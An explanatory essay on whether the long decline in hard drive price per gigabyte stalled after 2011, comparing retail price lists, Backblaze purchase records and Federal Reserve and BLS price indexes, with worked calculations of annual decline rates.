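# The flattening of hard drive prices after 2011 and whether storage cost decline has stalled

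## How storage prices are measured and how the question arose

A hard drive, or HDD, stores data as magnetized regions on spinning disks. For about three decades the price of storing a given amount of data on one fell by roughly 40% a year, but between 2011 and 2015 it barely fell. The research group AI Impacts noted the change in *Costs of information storage* (2015) while estimating the cost of hardware equal to a human brain. Prices later fell again, though more slowly, and then rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. Whether the long decline has stalled depends on which prices and years one looks at, and on what one means by "stalled".

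### Capacity and price per gigabyte

The disks in a hard drive, called platters, have a thin magnetic coating on both sides. A head floats over each surface and writes bits by magnetizing tiny patches of the coating in one direction or another. It reads the bits by sensing those directions. A drive's capacity is its areal density (bits per square inch of surface) multiplied by the usable area of each surface and the number of surfaces.

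Kubiatowicz (2026), in a computer science lecture at Berkeley, describes a 2023 Seagate drive that holds 24 terabytes (TB) on ten platters with twenty heads. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The drive stores 1.26 trillion bits per square inch. (The slide gives the density in terabytes but must mean terabits.) Its capacity is 192 trillion bits, or 9.6 trillion per surface, which implies that each surface has a recording area of about 7.6 square inches, a little less than a playing card.

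Manufacturers can do little to increase the area of the platters, which have to fit a case of standard size. They can add platters, but they have to pay for each one and its two heads. Packing the bits closer together increases capacity without adding parts, which is why, as the Computer History Museum's *The Storage Engine* explains, higher density has usually given the lowest cost per bit. In *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), David Rosenthal, an engineer who writes about the economics of long-term data storage, cites a colleague's estimate that rising density accounts for about three quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte.

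Dividing a drive's price by its capacity makes prices comparable over time, since a drive bought today holds far more than one bought for the same money ten years ago. Kubiatowicz lists a 24 TB drive at $479, which is about $20 per terabyte or 2 cents per gigabyte.

Price per gigabyte can mislead, however, because some of the cost of a drive is the same whatever its capacity. *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* reports that in December 2020 the retailer Newegg charged about $40 for both a 250 GB desktop drive and a 1 TB one, so the price per gigabyte differed fourfold between two products that cost nearly the same to make. New models also distort the measure. In one American shop in April 2013, Rosenthal found that the cheapest 4 TB drive, then the latest generation, cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, against 4.3 cents for 3 TB, 5 cents for 2 TB and 7 cents for 1 TB. A price series based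 on the largest drive would have been more than 50% higher that month than one based on the drive with the lowest price per gigabyte.

Most long price histories track the lowest available price. The hard drive series in Stanford's *Memory Prices*, for example, records the lowest listed retail price, rather than an average or the contract price that a large buyer negotiates. All of these prices differ from the cost per terabyte, which is what the manufacturer spends to make a terabyte of capacity. When drives are scarce, prices can rise while that cost stays the same or falls.

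### The arithmetic of a falling price

Suppose a gigabyte costs P₀ at the start of a period and P₁ at the end, n years later. The annual rate of decline is the constant yearly percentage fall that, compounded, links the two:

r = 1 − (P₁ / P₀)^(1/n)

AI Impacts' long-run figure is a tenfold fall in price every 4.6 years. Here P₁/P₀ is 0.1 and n is 4.6, so each year's price is 0.1^(1/4.6), or 60.6%, of the previous year's, and the annual decline r is 39.4%. (Each year's fall starts from a lower price than the last, so dividing the total fall of 90% by 4.6 years gives too low a rate, about 20% a year.) A tenfold fall is one order of magnitude, and a thousandfold fall is three. The halving time, the number of years in which the price drops by half, is log 2 / −log(1 − r), which here is 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

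| Annual rate of decline | Halving time (years) | Time for a tenfold fall (years) | What $100 of storage costs ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.2 | 3.9 | $0.25 |
| 39.4% | 1.4 | 4.6 | $0.67 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.5 | $2.82 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 14.2 | $19.69 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 44.9 | $59.87 |

Writers on storage state rates of price decline in different forms. Komorowski, in *History of HDD Cost*, found that the space a dollar buys had doubled every 14 months over thirty years, which means the price fell 45% a year. Kubiatowicz tells students that cost used to halve every 18 months or faster, a fall of 37% a year or more. Klein (2017), in *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*, gives prices of about $500,000 per gigabyte in 1981 and just under 3 cents in 2017, which also works out to a fall of 37% a year. All three rates are roughly 40%, but the differences compound. After ten years, storage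 that had fallen by 37% a year would cost about four times as much as storage that had fallen by 45%.

The growth rate of capacity per dollar is also easy to confuse with the rate at which the price per gigabyte falls. If the capacity that a dollar buys grows by 40% in a year, the price per gigabyte falls by 29%, since 1/1.4 is 0.71. For the price to fall by 39.4%, capacity per dollar has to grow by 65%.

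Prices that change by factors of millions are best plotted on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. A drop from $10 to $1 covers the same distance as a drop from 10 cents to 1 cent, and a price that falls at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line. If the rate slows, the line flattens. On a linear chart, even a price that falls at a constant percentage rate appears to plunge and then level off, so flattening there is not evidence that the rate has slowed.

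The closer storage prices come to flat, the more the choice between nominal and inflation-adjusted prices affects whether the decline appears to have stalled. A nominal price is the price in dollars at the time of sale, and an inflation-adjusted, or real, price restates it in the dollars of one chosen year. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024), which covers 1956 to 2023, gives prices in constant 2020 dollars, adjusted using the Consumer Price Index, a measure of what urban Americans pay for a broad basket of goods and services. With inflation at 3% a year, an annual nominal fall of 39.4% becomes a real fall of about 41%, which is only slightly larger. But a nominal price that stays flat still falls by about 3% a year in real terms.

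### Kryder's law and the Kryder rate

The long improvement in hard drives got its popular name from *Kryder's Law*, an article by Chip Walter in the August 2005 issue of Scientific American. The article profiled Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive manufacturer Seagate, and focused on density. Walter reported that a square inch of disk had gone from holding 2,000 bits in 1956 to 100 billion, and that capacity had grown a thousandfold within the previous fifteen years. The article mentions only in passing that prices fell as density rose.

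Walter did not state Kryder's law as a formula with a growth rate, and later writers supplied different rates. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) says density grows by a factor of 1,000 every 10.5 years, which is a doubling every 13 months, or about 90% a year. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) says it more than doubles every two years, or grows a little over 41% a year. Walter's own figure, a thousandfold increase in fifteen years, works out to a doubling every 18 months, or 59% a year. Because these rates differ so much, saying that the industry has fallen behind Kryder's law means little without specifying which version.

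Rosenthal restated the idea in terms of price. If density grows exponentially while the drive stays the same size and costs about the same, the price per gigabyte must fall exponentially too. The Register quotes him defining the Kryder rate as "the annual percentage drop in $/GB". The step from density to price is reasonable but imprecise. Doubling density every two years would, by itself, lower the price per gigabyte by only 29% a year, and any further decline had to come from something else, such as cheaper manufacturing or lower profits.

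In a talk at Seagate in May 2014, Rosenthal argued that the rate had already dropped. He said people could no longer assume that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, because the later years would no longer cost next to nothing. The talk relied on a chart by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which disk storage cost about seven times what it would have cost had the pre-2010 rate continued. If prices had stayed flat for four years instead of falling 40% a year, they would have ended up nearly eight times as high, so Gupta's chart implies that they had hardly moved since 2010.

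### The AI Impacts claim of July 2015

AI Impacts came to the subject through the cost of brain-equivalent hardware, which its *Costs of human-level hardware* breaks into components, including information storage. Storage was a very small component. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) puts it at $300 to $3,000 in all, whereas hardware to match the brain's internal communication would have cost $200 million or more at the time. Perhaps for that reason, the page on storage prices is short. It gives a price of about $0.03 per gigabyte for cheap storage in 2015, and reports that the price had fallen in the long run by an order of magnitude roughly every 4.6 years but had not dropped substantially since 2011.

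If the price had kept falling by 39.4% a year, it would have dropped 86% in four years. Even a moderate decline over that period would have been a sharp break with the past.

The claim is based on two charts. One, of hard drive prices collected by Komorowski, shows a fall of about six and a half orders of magnitude between 1985 and 2015. The other covers storage "in various formats" and shows a fall of thirteen orders of magnitude between 1955 and 2015. Both work out to 4.6 years per order of magnitude, and AI Impacts remarks that the rate is exactly the same. In a footnote, it adds that the underlying datasets "look somewhat different" and that it had not assessed how different they are.

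The agreement between the two charts is probably a coincidence. The Computer History Museum puts the price of the first disk storage, in 1956, at $10,000 per megabyte, or $10 million per gigabyte. A fall from that price to 3 cents per gigabyte is eight and a half orders of magnitude, not thirteen. A chart of several formats can easily start with something much more expensive than a disk, such as early computer memory, and end with a hard drive, in which case its slope doesn't describe any single technology. For hard drives alone, the Museum's figure implies a nominal fall of about 28% a year over the whole period.

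Komorowski's series implies a price of about $95,000 per gigabyte in 1985, six and a half orders of magnitude above 3 cents. If a gigabyte of disk cost $10 million in 1956, its price fell by only about 15% a year over the first three decades. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so the fall in constant dollars was nearer 19% a year. This is a rough calculation from two sources that may not have priced the same things, but it suggests that the 40% annual decline lasted for one long period and was not the technology's usual rate. AI Impacts fitted no trend to either chart, so the 39% rate rests on the Komorowski chart, and the evidence for a stall is how the last few years of both charts look.

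AI Impacts took more care with a later page on DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory. In *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, Asya Bergal overlaid two datasets, converted both to 2020 dollars and calculated the rates of decline. In the longer dataset, the price fell by 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010 onward. In the other, the recent rate was 12%. Factory floods and recording problems specific to hard drives could not have directly slowed the decline in DRAM prices. The disk page has had no similar revision, and a wiki copy, AI Impacts (2015), last updated in November 2020, repeats the old figures.

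### Four meanings of "stalled"

People who say that the decline has stalled may have any of four things in mind, and later sections test each of them.

The most modest meaning of "stalled" is a pause, in which prices stay flat for a few years and then resume their former rate of decline. In its sentence about 2011 to 2015, AI Impacts claims only that prices were flat in those years. A pause has a temporary cause, such as damage to a factory. On a logarithmic chart it appears as a step, after which the line runs parallel to its old path. Prices may or may not later return to that path.

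AI Impacts also suspected that the rate of decline had permanently fallen, writing that the slow years came "seemingly as part of a longer term flattening". Prices would keep falling, but at 10% or 15% a year instead of 40%. *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, by Backblaze, fits this reading. The company, which stores backups for its customers and buys drives by the thousand, found that its cost per gigabyte kept falling from 2009 to 2022. When AI Impacts wrote, only a few years of data were available, which was hardly enough to distinguish a lasting slowdown from a temporary one.

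The claim that prices have stopped falling is much stronger, and people make it more often than their data warrant. Klein wrote for Backblaze in 2017 that "the race to zero is over: nobody won", but the same article reports that the average price fell 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, or 14% a year. *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* has better evidence, with no real fall between the middle of 2019 and the end of 2020, but that covers only eighteen months. Showing that the decline has ended would require a long period of flat prices and, preferably, a reason why making a terabyte can't get any cheaper.

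Finally, prices may rise. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), drawing on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that contract prices had risen for five consecutive quarters by June 2026. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that hard drives and solid-state drives (SSDs, which store data on chips) had both doubled in price by September. A rise is compatible with any of the other readings, since it can interrupt a decline that later resumes or occur while manufacturing costs are still falling.

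The choice of endpoints can also change the measured rate a great deal, because a compound rate depends only on its two endpoints. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, reviewed eight years of receipts for a home server and found a low of $11.11 per terabyte in October 2023. A 20 TB model that cost $12.50 per terabyte in November 2024 was listed at $27.50 per terabyte two years later. Measured from the $30 per terabyte that AI Impacts recorded in 2015, prices fell by about 11% a year to the 2023 receipt, but by less than 1% a year to the November 2026 listing.

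## Retail price lists and one buyer's purchase records

Most accounts of the long fall in hard drive prices rely on old advertisements and price lists collected by a few people, as do both charts that AI Impacts used. Backblaze's purchase records are a useful check on this data because they show what one company paid for its drives before, during and after the years in dispute.

### Where the lists come from

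John McCallum compiled the longest list. He was an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore from 1998 to 2001, according to AI Impacts. In a note that Our World in Data reproduces, McCallum describes his entries as generally "the lowest priced disk drives for which I found prices at the time". The list starts in 1956 and covers only nine of the years before 1979, but it has at least one entry for every year from 1979 to 2023. McCallum also listed floppy drives because ordinary people could afford them, although they did not have the lowest price per megabyte.

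Komorowski, a software engineer, collected old prices to see how the price of a gigabyte had changed over thirty years. Klein credits him with documenting the price curve through March 2014. AIwire's *Price Erosion, Weak Demand Rattle Storage Market*, which reproduced his chart later that year, put the price at 3 cents per gigabyte, less than half the price five years earlier.

Havard Blok's chart of storage prices in various formats is only partly independent of McCallum's data, because AI Impacts notes that Blok drew mostly on it. AI Impacts' headline price of 3 cents per gigabyte also comes from McCallum, whose entry for May 2015 is $0.0000317 per megabyte. The retail evidence behind the 2015 claim therefore amounts to two collections, McCallum's and Komorowski's, both compiled from whatever old prices the two men could find.

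Old prices are easy to misread. *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space*, an earlier list, used advertised drives with the lowest cost per megabyte, as McCallum did, but gave most of the prices in Canadian dollars. OS/2 Museum, a website on computing history, traced an error in another web list to a Canadian Radio Shack catalogue. The list had a 40 MB Western Digital drive at $1,199 in March 1989, when American mail-order shops sold drives of that size for $399 to $500. Whoever copied the price had mistaken Canadian dollars for American ones. Even after conversion, the price was about $1,000. The drive was mounted on a plug-in card with its own controller, and Radio Shack charged a lot for it. An American advertisement from the same summer offered what seems to be the same card for $549.

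That entry was about three times too high, but an error of this size has little effect on the annual rate calculated from a long series. If the first price in a series from 1989 to 2015 were three times too high, a true decline of 36.8% a year would appear as 39.4%. Over four years, a starting price only 30% too high would make a flat price seem to fall by 6% a year. The retail lists are therefore much better evidence for the long decline of about 40% a year than for what happened between 2011 and 2015.

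### What a lowest advertised price can show

The lowest advertised price per gigabyte is what a buyer would pay if they cared only about capacity. It suits comparisons over decades, when no model stays on sale throughout, because the series switches to a new drive whenever that drive offers a lower price per gigabyte. Whoever compiles the prices never has to judge how much better the new drive is.

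In a retail price list, a single listing can set the price for a whole month or year, even if the shop had only a few drives and sold none of them. This is a serious weakness during a shortage, because the list doesn't show how many drives a buyer could get. It also doesn't show what the average customer paid, or whether a price fell because drives had become cheaper to make or because a shop was clearing its stock.

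The cheapest drive may be a worse product. Backblaze does not buy shingled drives, which fit more data on a platter by overlapping the tracks. They sometimes cost less, but they are slow when reusing space that held deleted files. Someone compiling a price list by looking only for the lowest price per gigabyte will include them whenever they are cheapest.

Stanford has continued McCallum's list beyond 2024 using a different method. Each month it takes the cheapest new consumer drive sold by Amazon itself, using data from the price tracker Keepa, and accepts only certain Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba product lines. It excludes refurbished drives, data center drives and multi-drive packs. Stanford also removed McCallum's floppy drives and a multi-disk system that cost four to six times as much per gigabyte as single drives in the same months. These rules are sensible, but the newer prices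 all come from one retailer, whereas McCallum could use any seller. The source changed shortly before the price rises of 2025 and 2026, so the change could explain a small part of any jump in the series around that time.

### Rates of decline in the retail lists

David Byrne, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compared McCallum's list with one by Webb, who published a study of retail prices for single drives in 2011. The table gives the annual rates of decline from Byrne's *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation* (2015).

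| Period | McCallum | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 40% | 48% |
| 1996–2003 | 51% | 52% |
| 2003–2010 | 34% | 35% |
| 2010–2014 | 13% | – |

The two researchers' estimates of the annual price decline agree to within a percentage point from 1996 onward. For the earlier years they differ by eight points, which over eight years compounds to a threefold difference in how far prices fell.

McCallum's rates compound to a decline of 42% a year from 1988 to 2010, close to the usual figure of 40%, but the decline was never steady. At the pace of 1996 to 2003, the price halved in about a year. Halving took twenty months at the pace of 2003 to 2010, and five years at the pace after 2010. The decline had therefore already slowed considerably before the October 2011 floods in Thailand damaged much of the industry's supply chain.

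Webb's data show that most of that earlier slowdown came after 2003. Byrne also quotes Webb's rates of decline for two other periods, 57.2% a year from 1995 to 2000 and 40.5% a year from 2000 to 2010. If prices fell by 35% a year from 2003 to 2010, they must have fallen by about 52% a year from 2000 to 2003 to give 40.5% for the decade. That is much closer to the rate before 2000 than to the rate after 2003.

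McCallum's annual decline of 13% for 2010 to 2014 compounds to a total fall of 43%, which seems inconsistent with prices that barely moved. The starting year probably explains the difference. Prices were still dropping fast in 2010 and for most of 2011, so the period combines the end of the rapid decline with the nearly flat years that followed.

The later entries suggest that this slower pace continued. *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*, which takes most of its data from McCallum, puts the cheapest drives at 1.9 cents per gigabyte in mid-2019, down about 12% a year from McCallum's 3.17 cents in May 2015. The same post gives the total fall since 2000 as roughly 97%. This must be an understatement, because McCallum's rates imply a fall of about 99.6% by 2014. A 97% fall would leave the price about eight times as high as a 99.6% fall would.

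Other people's records give conflicting results. Niall Douglas (2025), in *Niall's virtual diary archives*, has compared storage prices every June since 2012. In June 2025 he found hard drives 28% cheaper than a year earlier, despite a new 10% American import tariff, and attributed most of the fall to a slump in demand. *Flat Prices for Storage* (WirelessMoves, 2025), which uses prices paid in euros, calculates that the hardware for a terabyte cost the same in 2025 as ten years earlier. That comparison uses only two dates, so it would miss any fall and recovery between them.

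### What Backblaze paid

Backblaze has kept purchase records since 2009, and by November 2022 they covered 265,332 drives. The company buys under contracts that guarantee prices and delivery dates. Backblaze says this can add a dollar or two per drive compared with the best retail offer, but that retailers with such offers could not deliver 12,000 drives on a given day. Its average price therefore differs from both the lowest price on the market and what a typical consumer pays. The table compares its figures with the retail prices above.

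| Date | Cents per GB | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 11.4 | Backblaze |
| January 2011 | 6 | Backblaze |
| September 2011 | 4.4 | Backblaze |
| September 2013 | 4.4 | Backblaze |
| 2014 | 3 | AIwire |
| January 2015 | 3.8 | Backblaze |
| May 2015 | 3.2 | McCallum |
| January 2017 | 2.8 | Backblaze |
| End of 2017 | 3.3 | Backblaze |
| Mid-2019 | 1.9 | Mostly McCallum |
| November 2022 | 1.44 | Backblaze |

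Klein reports that the average fell from 11 cents to 6 in the two years to January 2011, or by 26% a year, and by 14% a year between January 2015 and January 2017. From the end of 2017 to November 2022, it fell from 3.3 cents to 1.44, or by about 15% a year.

Backblaze's own summary makes the decline look much slower. It says that the price fell by 0.52% per month from January 2009, a figure it appears to have reached by dividing the total fall of 87.4% by the 167 months in the period. As with annual rates, dividing in this way gives too low a figure. A price that started at 11.4 cents and really dropped by 0.52% a month would have been 4.8 cents in November 2022, more than three times what Backblaze was paying. The monthly rate that links the two prices is

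1 − (1.44 / 11.4)^(1/167) = 1.2%

or about 14% a year. The company's figure for 2017 to 2022, "over 9% per year", seems to contain the same mistake: the total fall was 56.36%, and a sixth of that is 9.4%.

An average of this kind also depends on which drives the company chose to buy. In September 2011 Backblaze was buying almost only one 3 TB Hitachi model, at about $130 each. Two months later, after the floods, the same drive cost $249, or 8.3 cents per gigabyte. Backblaze's average never rose above 6.4 cents, because it switched to Seagate and Western Digital drives and to external drives that it removed from their cases. It still spent about half a million dollars more over two years than it would have if prices had followed the old trend. A price series for the Hitachi drive alone would have shown a much sharper spike, then ended when the model disappeared from the market.

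### The 6 TB drives that stayed expensive

Backblaze's charts repeatedly show the early premium on new drive sizes, and Blocks and Files' *Backblaze predicts HDD prices will fall to 1¢/GB by mid-2025* describes several cases. For example, Backblaze paid more per gigabyte for 2 TB drives than for 1.5 TB drives for some months in 2009 and 2010, and more for 4 TB drives than for 3 TB drives in 2012 and 2013. The premium normally disappears soon. Klein recalls that 3 TB drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2 TB drives within a few months in 2011.

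By July 2017, 6 TB drives had been on sale for at least three years, but Backblaze had never been able to buy them for less per gigabyte than 4 TB drives. The 8 TB drives were only just getting close to the 4 TB price per gigabyte.

At the time, Amazon sold a 1 TB Seagate consumer drive for $49.99 and a 4 TB one for $99.99, with each additional terabyte adding $16 or $17. At that rate, a 6 TB drive would have cost about $133 and an 8 TB drive about $167, but Amazon charged $240 and $307. The 6 TB drive would have had to sell for $150 to match the 4 TB drive's 2.5 cents per gigabyte.

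Klein wondered whether consumers had decided that 4 TB was big enough, so that manufacturers never sold enough larger drives to bring down the cost of each one. The prices alone can't answer this, because they would look much the same if larger drives were simply more expensive to build.

The price per gigabyte had been falling both because existing drive sizes became cheaper and because new, larger drives undercut them. Existing sizes continued to become cheaper, and a 4 TB drive that cost Backblaze about 4 cents per gigabyte in 2013 cost less in 2017. But for several years no larger drive was cheaper per gigabyte than the 4 TB drive. That had changed by December 2020, when *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* found that 8 TB drives had become the best value, at 1.9 cents per gigabyte, and that some 14 TB and 16 TB drives cost 2.1 cents. In 2022, Backblaze concluded that nearly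 every new size eventually becomes cheaper per gigabyte than the one before it.

The premium on large drives probably also explains why Backblaze's two figures for 2017 differ. Klein's article gives an average of 2.8 cents in January 2017, but the company's 2022 post starts its calculation for 2017 to 2022 at 3.3 cents. The post dates that price to the end of 2017, when Backblaze was buying mainly 8 TB drives. According to Blocks and Files, the calculation covers only 8, 12, 14 and 16 TB drives, so it omits the cheap 4 TB drives that had held down the earlier average. Backblaze does not discuss the difference, but a change in the drives it was buying would be enough to explain it, even if no model rose in price.

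The average fell from 3.8 cents in January 2015 to 1.44 cents in November 2022, or by 12% a year. It fell by 14% a year in the two years to January 2017 and by 15% a year after the end of 2017. The overall rate is lower because it includes the months of 2017 in which the average rose.

### How the choice of months changes the result

Backblaze's figures are detailed enough to test how much the apparent stall depends on where one starts and stops counting.

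| First month | Last month | Cents per GB | Total fall | Annual rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | September 2011 | 6 → 4.4 | 27% | 37% |
| September 2011 | September 2013 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 0% | 0% |
| September 2013 | January 2015 | 4.4 → 3.8 | 14% | 10% |
| January 2011 | January 2015 | 6 → 3.8 | 37% | 11% |
| September 2011 | January 2015 | 4.4 → 3.8 | 14% | 4% |

Backblaze's average price fell 11% a year from January 2011 to January 2015, which is slow by earlier standards but far from flat. From September 2011, it fell only 4% a year. The difference comes from the first eight months of 2011, when the average was falling at an annual rate of 37%, nearly as fast as in the decades before. The statement that prices had hardly dropped "since 2011" is therefore about right only if it means since the autumn of that year.

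Measuring from a date during the shortage instead makes the decline look faster. Backblaze's average peaked at 6.4 cents between October 2011 and September 2013. By January 2015 it had fallen 41% from that peak, which is about 15% a year if the peak came at the start of the shortage and more if it came later. Rosenthal's estimate from the same records is slightly affected by this problem. In *patting myself on back* (2017) on DSHR's Blog, he estimated by eye from Backblaze's chart that the price was around 5 cents in 2013 and half that in 2017, which implies a fall of 16% a year. The rate is 13% a year if measured from September 2013, when the average was back down to 4.4 cents, to January 2017.

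Under all of these choices, the price fell more slowly than it had before. If it had fallen by 39.4% a year from either January or September 2011, Backblaze would have been paying about 0.8 cents per gigabyte in January 2015, rather than the 3.8 cents it was paying.

The starting month matters much less over longer periods. The average fell by 11% a year from January 2011 to November 2022, and by 10% a year from September 2011 to November 2022. It fell by 11% a year in the four years to January 2015 and by 12% a year from then until November 2022, so the percentage decline did not keep slowing after 2015. Blocks and Files describes the curve in Backblaze's charts as becoming less steep, and the fall in cents per year did get smaller.

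The same records suggest that the decline did not return to its earlier rate after the floods. Backblaze's average was back to its pre-flood level in September 2013, and from then until November 2022 it fell by between 11% and 12% a year. If the floods had merely interrupted the decline, the average should have gone back to falling by something like 26% to 37% a year once the shortage ended.

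## Price indexes and industry totals

Retail lists and purchase records track particular drives. To cover a whole market, statisticians either average the price changes of identical products or divide the industry's total revenue by the total capacity it shipped. The results can differ widely. From 2009 to 2014, one American index of storage prices fell 22% a year and another fell less than 1%.

### How a matched-model index works

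A matched-model index uses only the price changes of identical products sold in successive periods. The International Monetary Fund's manual on producer prices explains this restriction by noting that if two items are not essentially the same, the ratio of their prices mixes a price change with the value of the difference in quality.

Suppose a market has only two drives.

| | 2 TB drive | 20 TB drive |
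|---|---|---|
| Price, first quarter | $60 | $300 |
| Units sold, first quarter | 100 | 20 |
| Share of revenue | 50% | 50% |
| Price, second quarter | $57 | $270 |
| Price change | −5% | −10% |

The index starts at 100. Each drive's price change counts in proportion to its share of revenue, so the average change is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.925, and the index falls to 92.5. For the third quarter the statistician works out new shares from second-quarter revenue, averages the new price changes and multiplies the result by 92.5. In symbols, with w for a product's revenue share and p for its price:

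Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × Σ wᵢ (pᵢ,ₜ / pᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Suppose a 24 TB drive arrives in the third quarter at $288, or $12 per terabyte, when the 20 TB drive costs $13.50 per terabyte. The new drive has no second-quarter price, so it cannot affect the index until the fourth quarter. A customer who switches to it saves 11%, but the index includes none of that saving. If the maker of the 20 TB drive has to cut its price to $240 to keep selling it, however, the index records the full 11% drop for that drive. The method therefore works well where competition quickly brings the prices of old products into line with those of new ones, as Byrne assumes it does for storage.

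A matched-model index can also exaggerate the decline in prices when new sizes start at a premium. If the 6 TB drive that Amazon sold for $240 in 2017 had later dropped to $150, the index would have shown a 37.5% fall, although anyone moving up from the 4 TB drive would have paid the same per terabyte as before. The IMF lists sampling, items that disappear from the market, and new goods as three possible sources of error in matched-model indexes.

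### The Federal Reserve's index

Byrne built his index from quarterly data for 2002 to 2014 on storage systems with three or more disks. The market research company IDC had collected the data, which covered worldwide factory revenue and units shipped for 703 models. Byrne split the models by features such as the type of network connection and the protection against disk failure. This gave him 1,564 items, which stayed on the market for an average of 11 quarters. He divided each item's revenue by the terabytes shipped to get a price per terabyte, then combined the price changes across items, weighting them by revenue.

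The table compares his results with the official indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles American price statistics, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses them to remove inflation from its figures for investment and GDP.

| Index | Annual fall, 2004–2009 | Annual fall, 2009–2014 | Annual fall, 2002–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, storage equipment | 30.1% | 21.9% | 27.8% |
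| BLS, storage equipment made in the US | 15.6% | 0.9% | 11.3% |
| BLS, imported computer accessories, peripherals and parts | 6.2% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| BEA, investment in storage equipment | 6.1% | 3.6% | 5.7% |

Storage prices almost stopped falling after 2009 according to the BLS producer index, but in Byrne's index they kept falling by more than a fifth every year, a slower rate than before. Byrne had less detailed data for small systems, sold for personal and small-office use, and could group them only by disk diameter. From 2008 to 2014, their price per gigabyte fell 22.5% a year, compared with 23.4% for large systems.

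### Why the official indexes barely fell

The most important difference is how the two indexes treat capacity. In Byrne's data, the capacity of a given item grew by an average of 34% a year while it was on sale. A storage system is a cabinet with controllers and slots for drives, and a manufacturer can sell the same cabinet for years while customers fill it with ever larger drives. To test the effect, Byrne recalculated his index using the price per machine instead of the price per terabyte. The recalculated index fell by only 5.7% a year, 22 percentage points more slowly than the original. The two results are consistent, since a machine that costs 5.7% less and holds 34% more has a price per terabyte about 30% lower.

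The Bureau of Labor Statistics can adjust for extra capacity only if it can find out what the capacity is worth. When a product changes, the bureau subtracts the estimated value of the improvement from the new price before comparing it with the old one. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a 10 TB system with a 13.4 TB system and keeps the price at $10,000. If the manufacturer reports that it would have charged $2,000 for the additional 3.4 TB, the adjusted price is $8,000 and the index shows a 20% fall. Without that information, the index may show no change.

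Byrne and Pinto (2015), in *The recent slowdown in high-tech equipment price declines*, describe what BLS analysts do when they have little information. They can treat the whole price difference between an old and a new product as inflation, treat all of it as a change in quality, or assume that the price moved in line with similar products. For personal computers and servers, the agency has a better method, a regression that estimates how much each technical feature adds to the price, but it does not use one for storage or other peripheral equipment. Byrne notes that it used such a regression when it introduced the storage index in 1993 but later stopped.

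Byrne considered several other explanations for the difference between his index and the BLS producer index. His index omits tape and optical drives, but American factories made very few of them. It also covers worldwide shipments, whereas the BLS index covers domestic production. To test whether this mattered, he built an index from the products of EMC, which had a large share of the American industry. It fell at about the same rate as his full index. The BLS also lacks revenue weights for individual items, so its index gives less weight to products that buyers are switching to because they have become cheaper. Byrne did not calculate how much this contributes, but little of the difference remains to be explained after the price-per-machine test.

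The BEA index is a weighted average of BLS domestic and import prices, so it has the same problems as those prices and one more. If a company switches from an American product to an identical but cheaper import, neither price has changed, so the index does not reflect the saving. Byrne and Pinto call this a potential bias and do not estimate its size. For computers, they do estimate the effect of giving more weight to import prices, which fall more slowly than domestic ones. If the import share had stayed at its 2008 level, the computer index would have fallen by about 8% a year from 2011 to 2013 instead of 4%. Both effects probably mattered less for storage, where imports had stayed at about half of the market since 2008. The import component is a bigger weakness because it covers accessories, peripherals and parts of every kind.

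According to *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021), the BEA worked with IBM in the 1980s on price indexes that adjusted for the quality of disk drives and other computing equipment, then replaced them with BLS indexes in the 1990s. Its later plans for better price measurement focused on software, medical equipment and communications equipment.

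Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Asset Prices*, compared the BEA's storage index with McCallum's list of the cheapest drives and found that the BEA index fell about 20 percentage points a year more slowly from 1985 to 2014. Byrne's index fell nearly as fast as McCallum's prices from 2002 to 2014. Byrne and Corrado also joined the sources into one long series, which falls 16.3% a year from 1959 to 1985, 27.3% from 1985 to 2010 and 23.4% from 2010 to 2015. The figure for 1959 to 1985 comes from the BEA's older index and is close to the 15% a year that the Computer History Museum's 1956 price implies for roughly the same decades. This is a second reason to think that the 40% decline began only in the 1980s. The figure for 1985 to 2010 is less useful because it averages McCallum's prices with the slower-falling BEA index for 1985 to 2001, so it is too low if McCallum is right.

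The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* for storage devices, set to 100 in December 2004, was still at about 50 in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 3% a year. Over the same period the Federal Reserve's index fell by almost 99%, or 19% a year. An index that only halved in two decades cannot be measuring price per terabyte, so its flatness after 2009 is not evidence of a stall. The Federal Reserve evidently agrees, since its *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) still lists storage devices among the few products for which it builds its own price index.

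### The updated series, 2000 to 2025

The Federal Reserve's *Computer Storage Price Index* extends Byrne's work back to 2000 and forward to the third quarter of 2025. These rates come from its annual averages.

| Period | Index (2008 = 100) | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 2,005.94 → 273.96 | −39% |
| 2004–2011 | 273.96 → 40.07 | −24% |
| 2011–2015 | 40.07 → 15.66 | −21% |
| 2015–2019 | 15.66 → 4.74 | −26% |
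| 2019–2023 | 4.74 → 2.53 | −15% |
| 2023–2024 | 2.53 → 3.42 | +35% |
| 2024 to first three quarters of 2025 | 3.42 → 2.76 | −19% |

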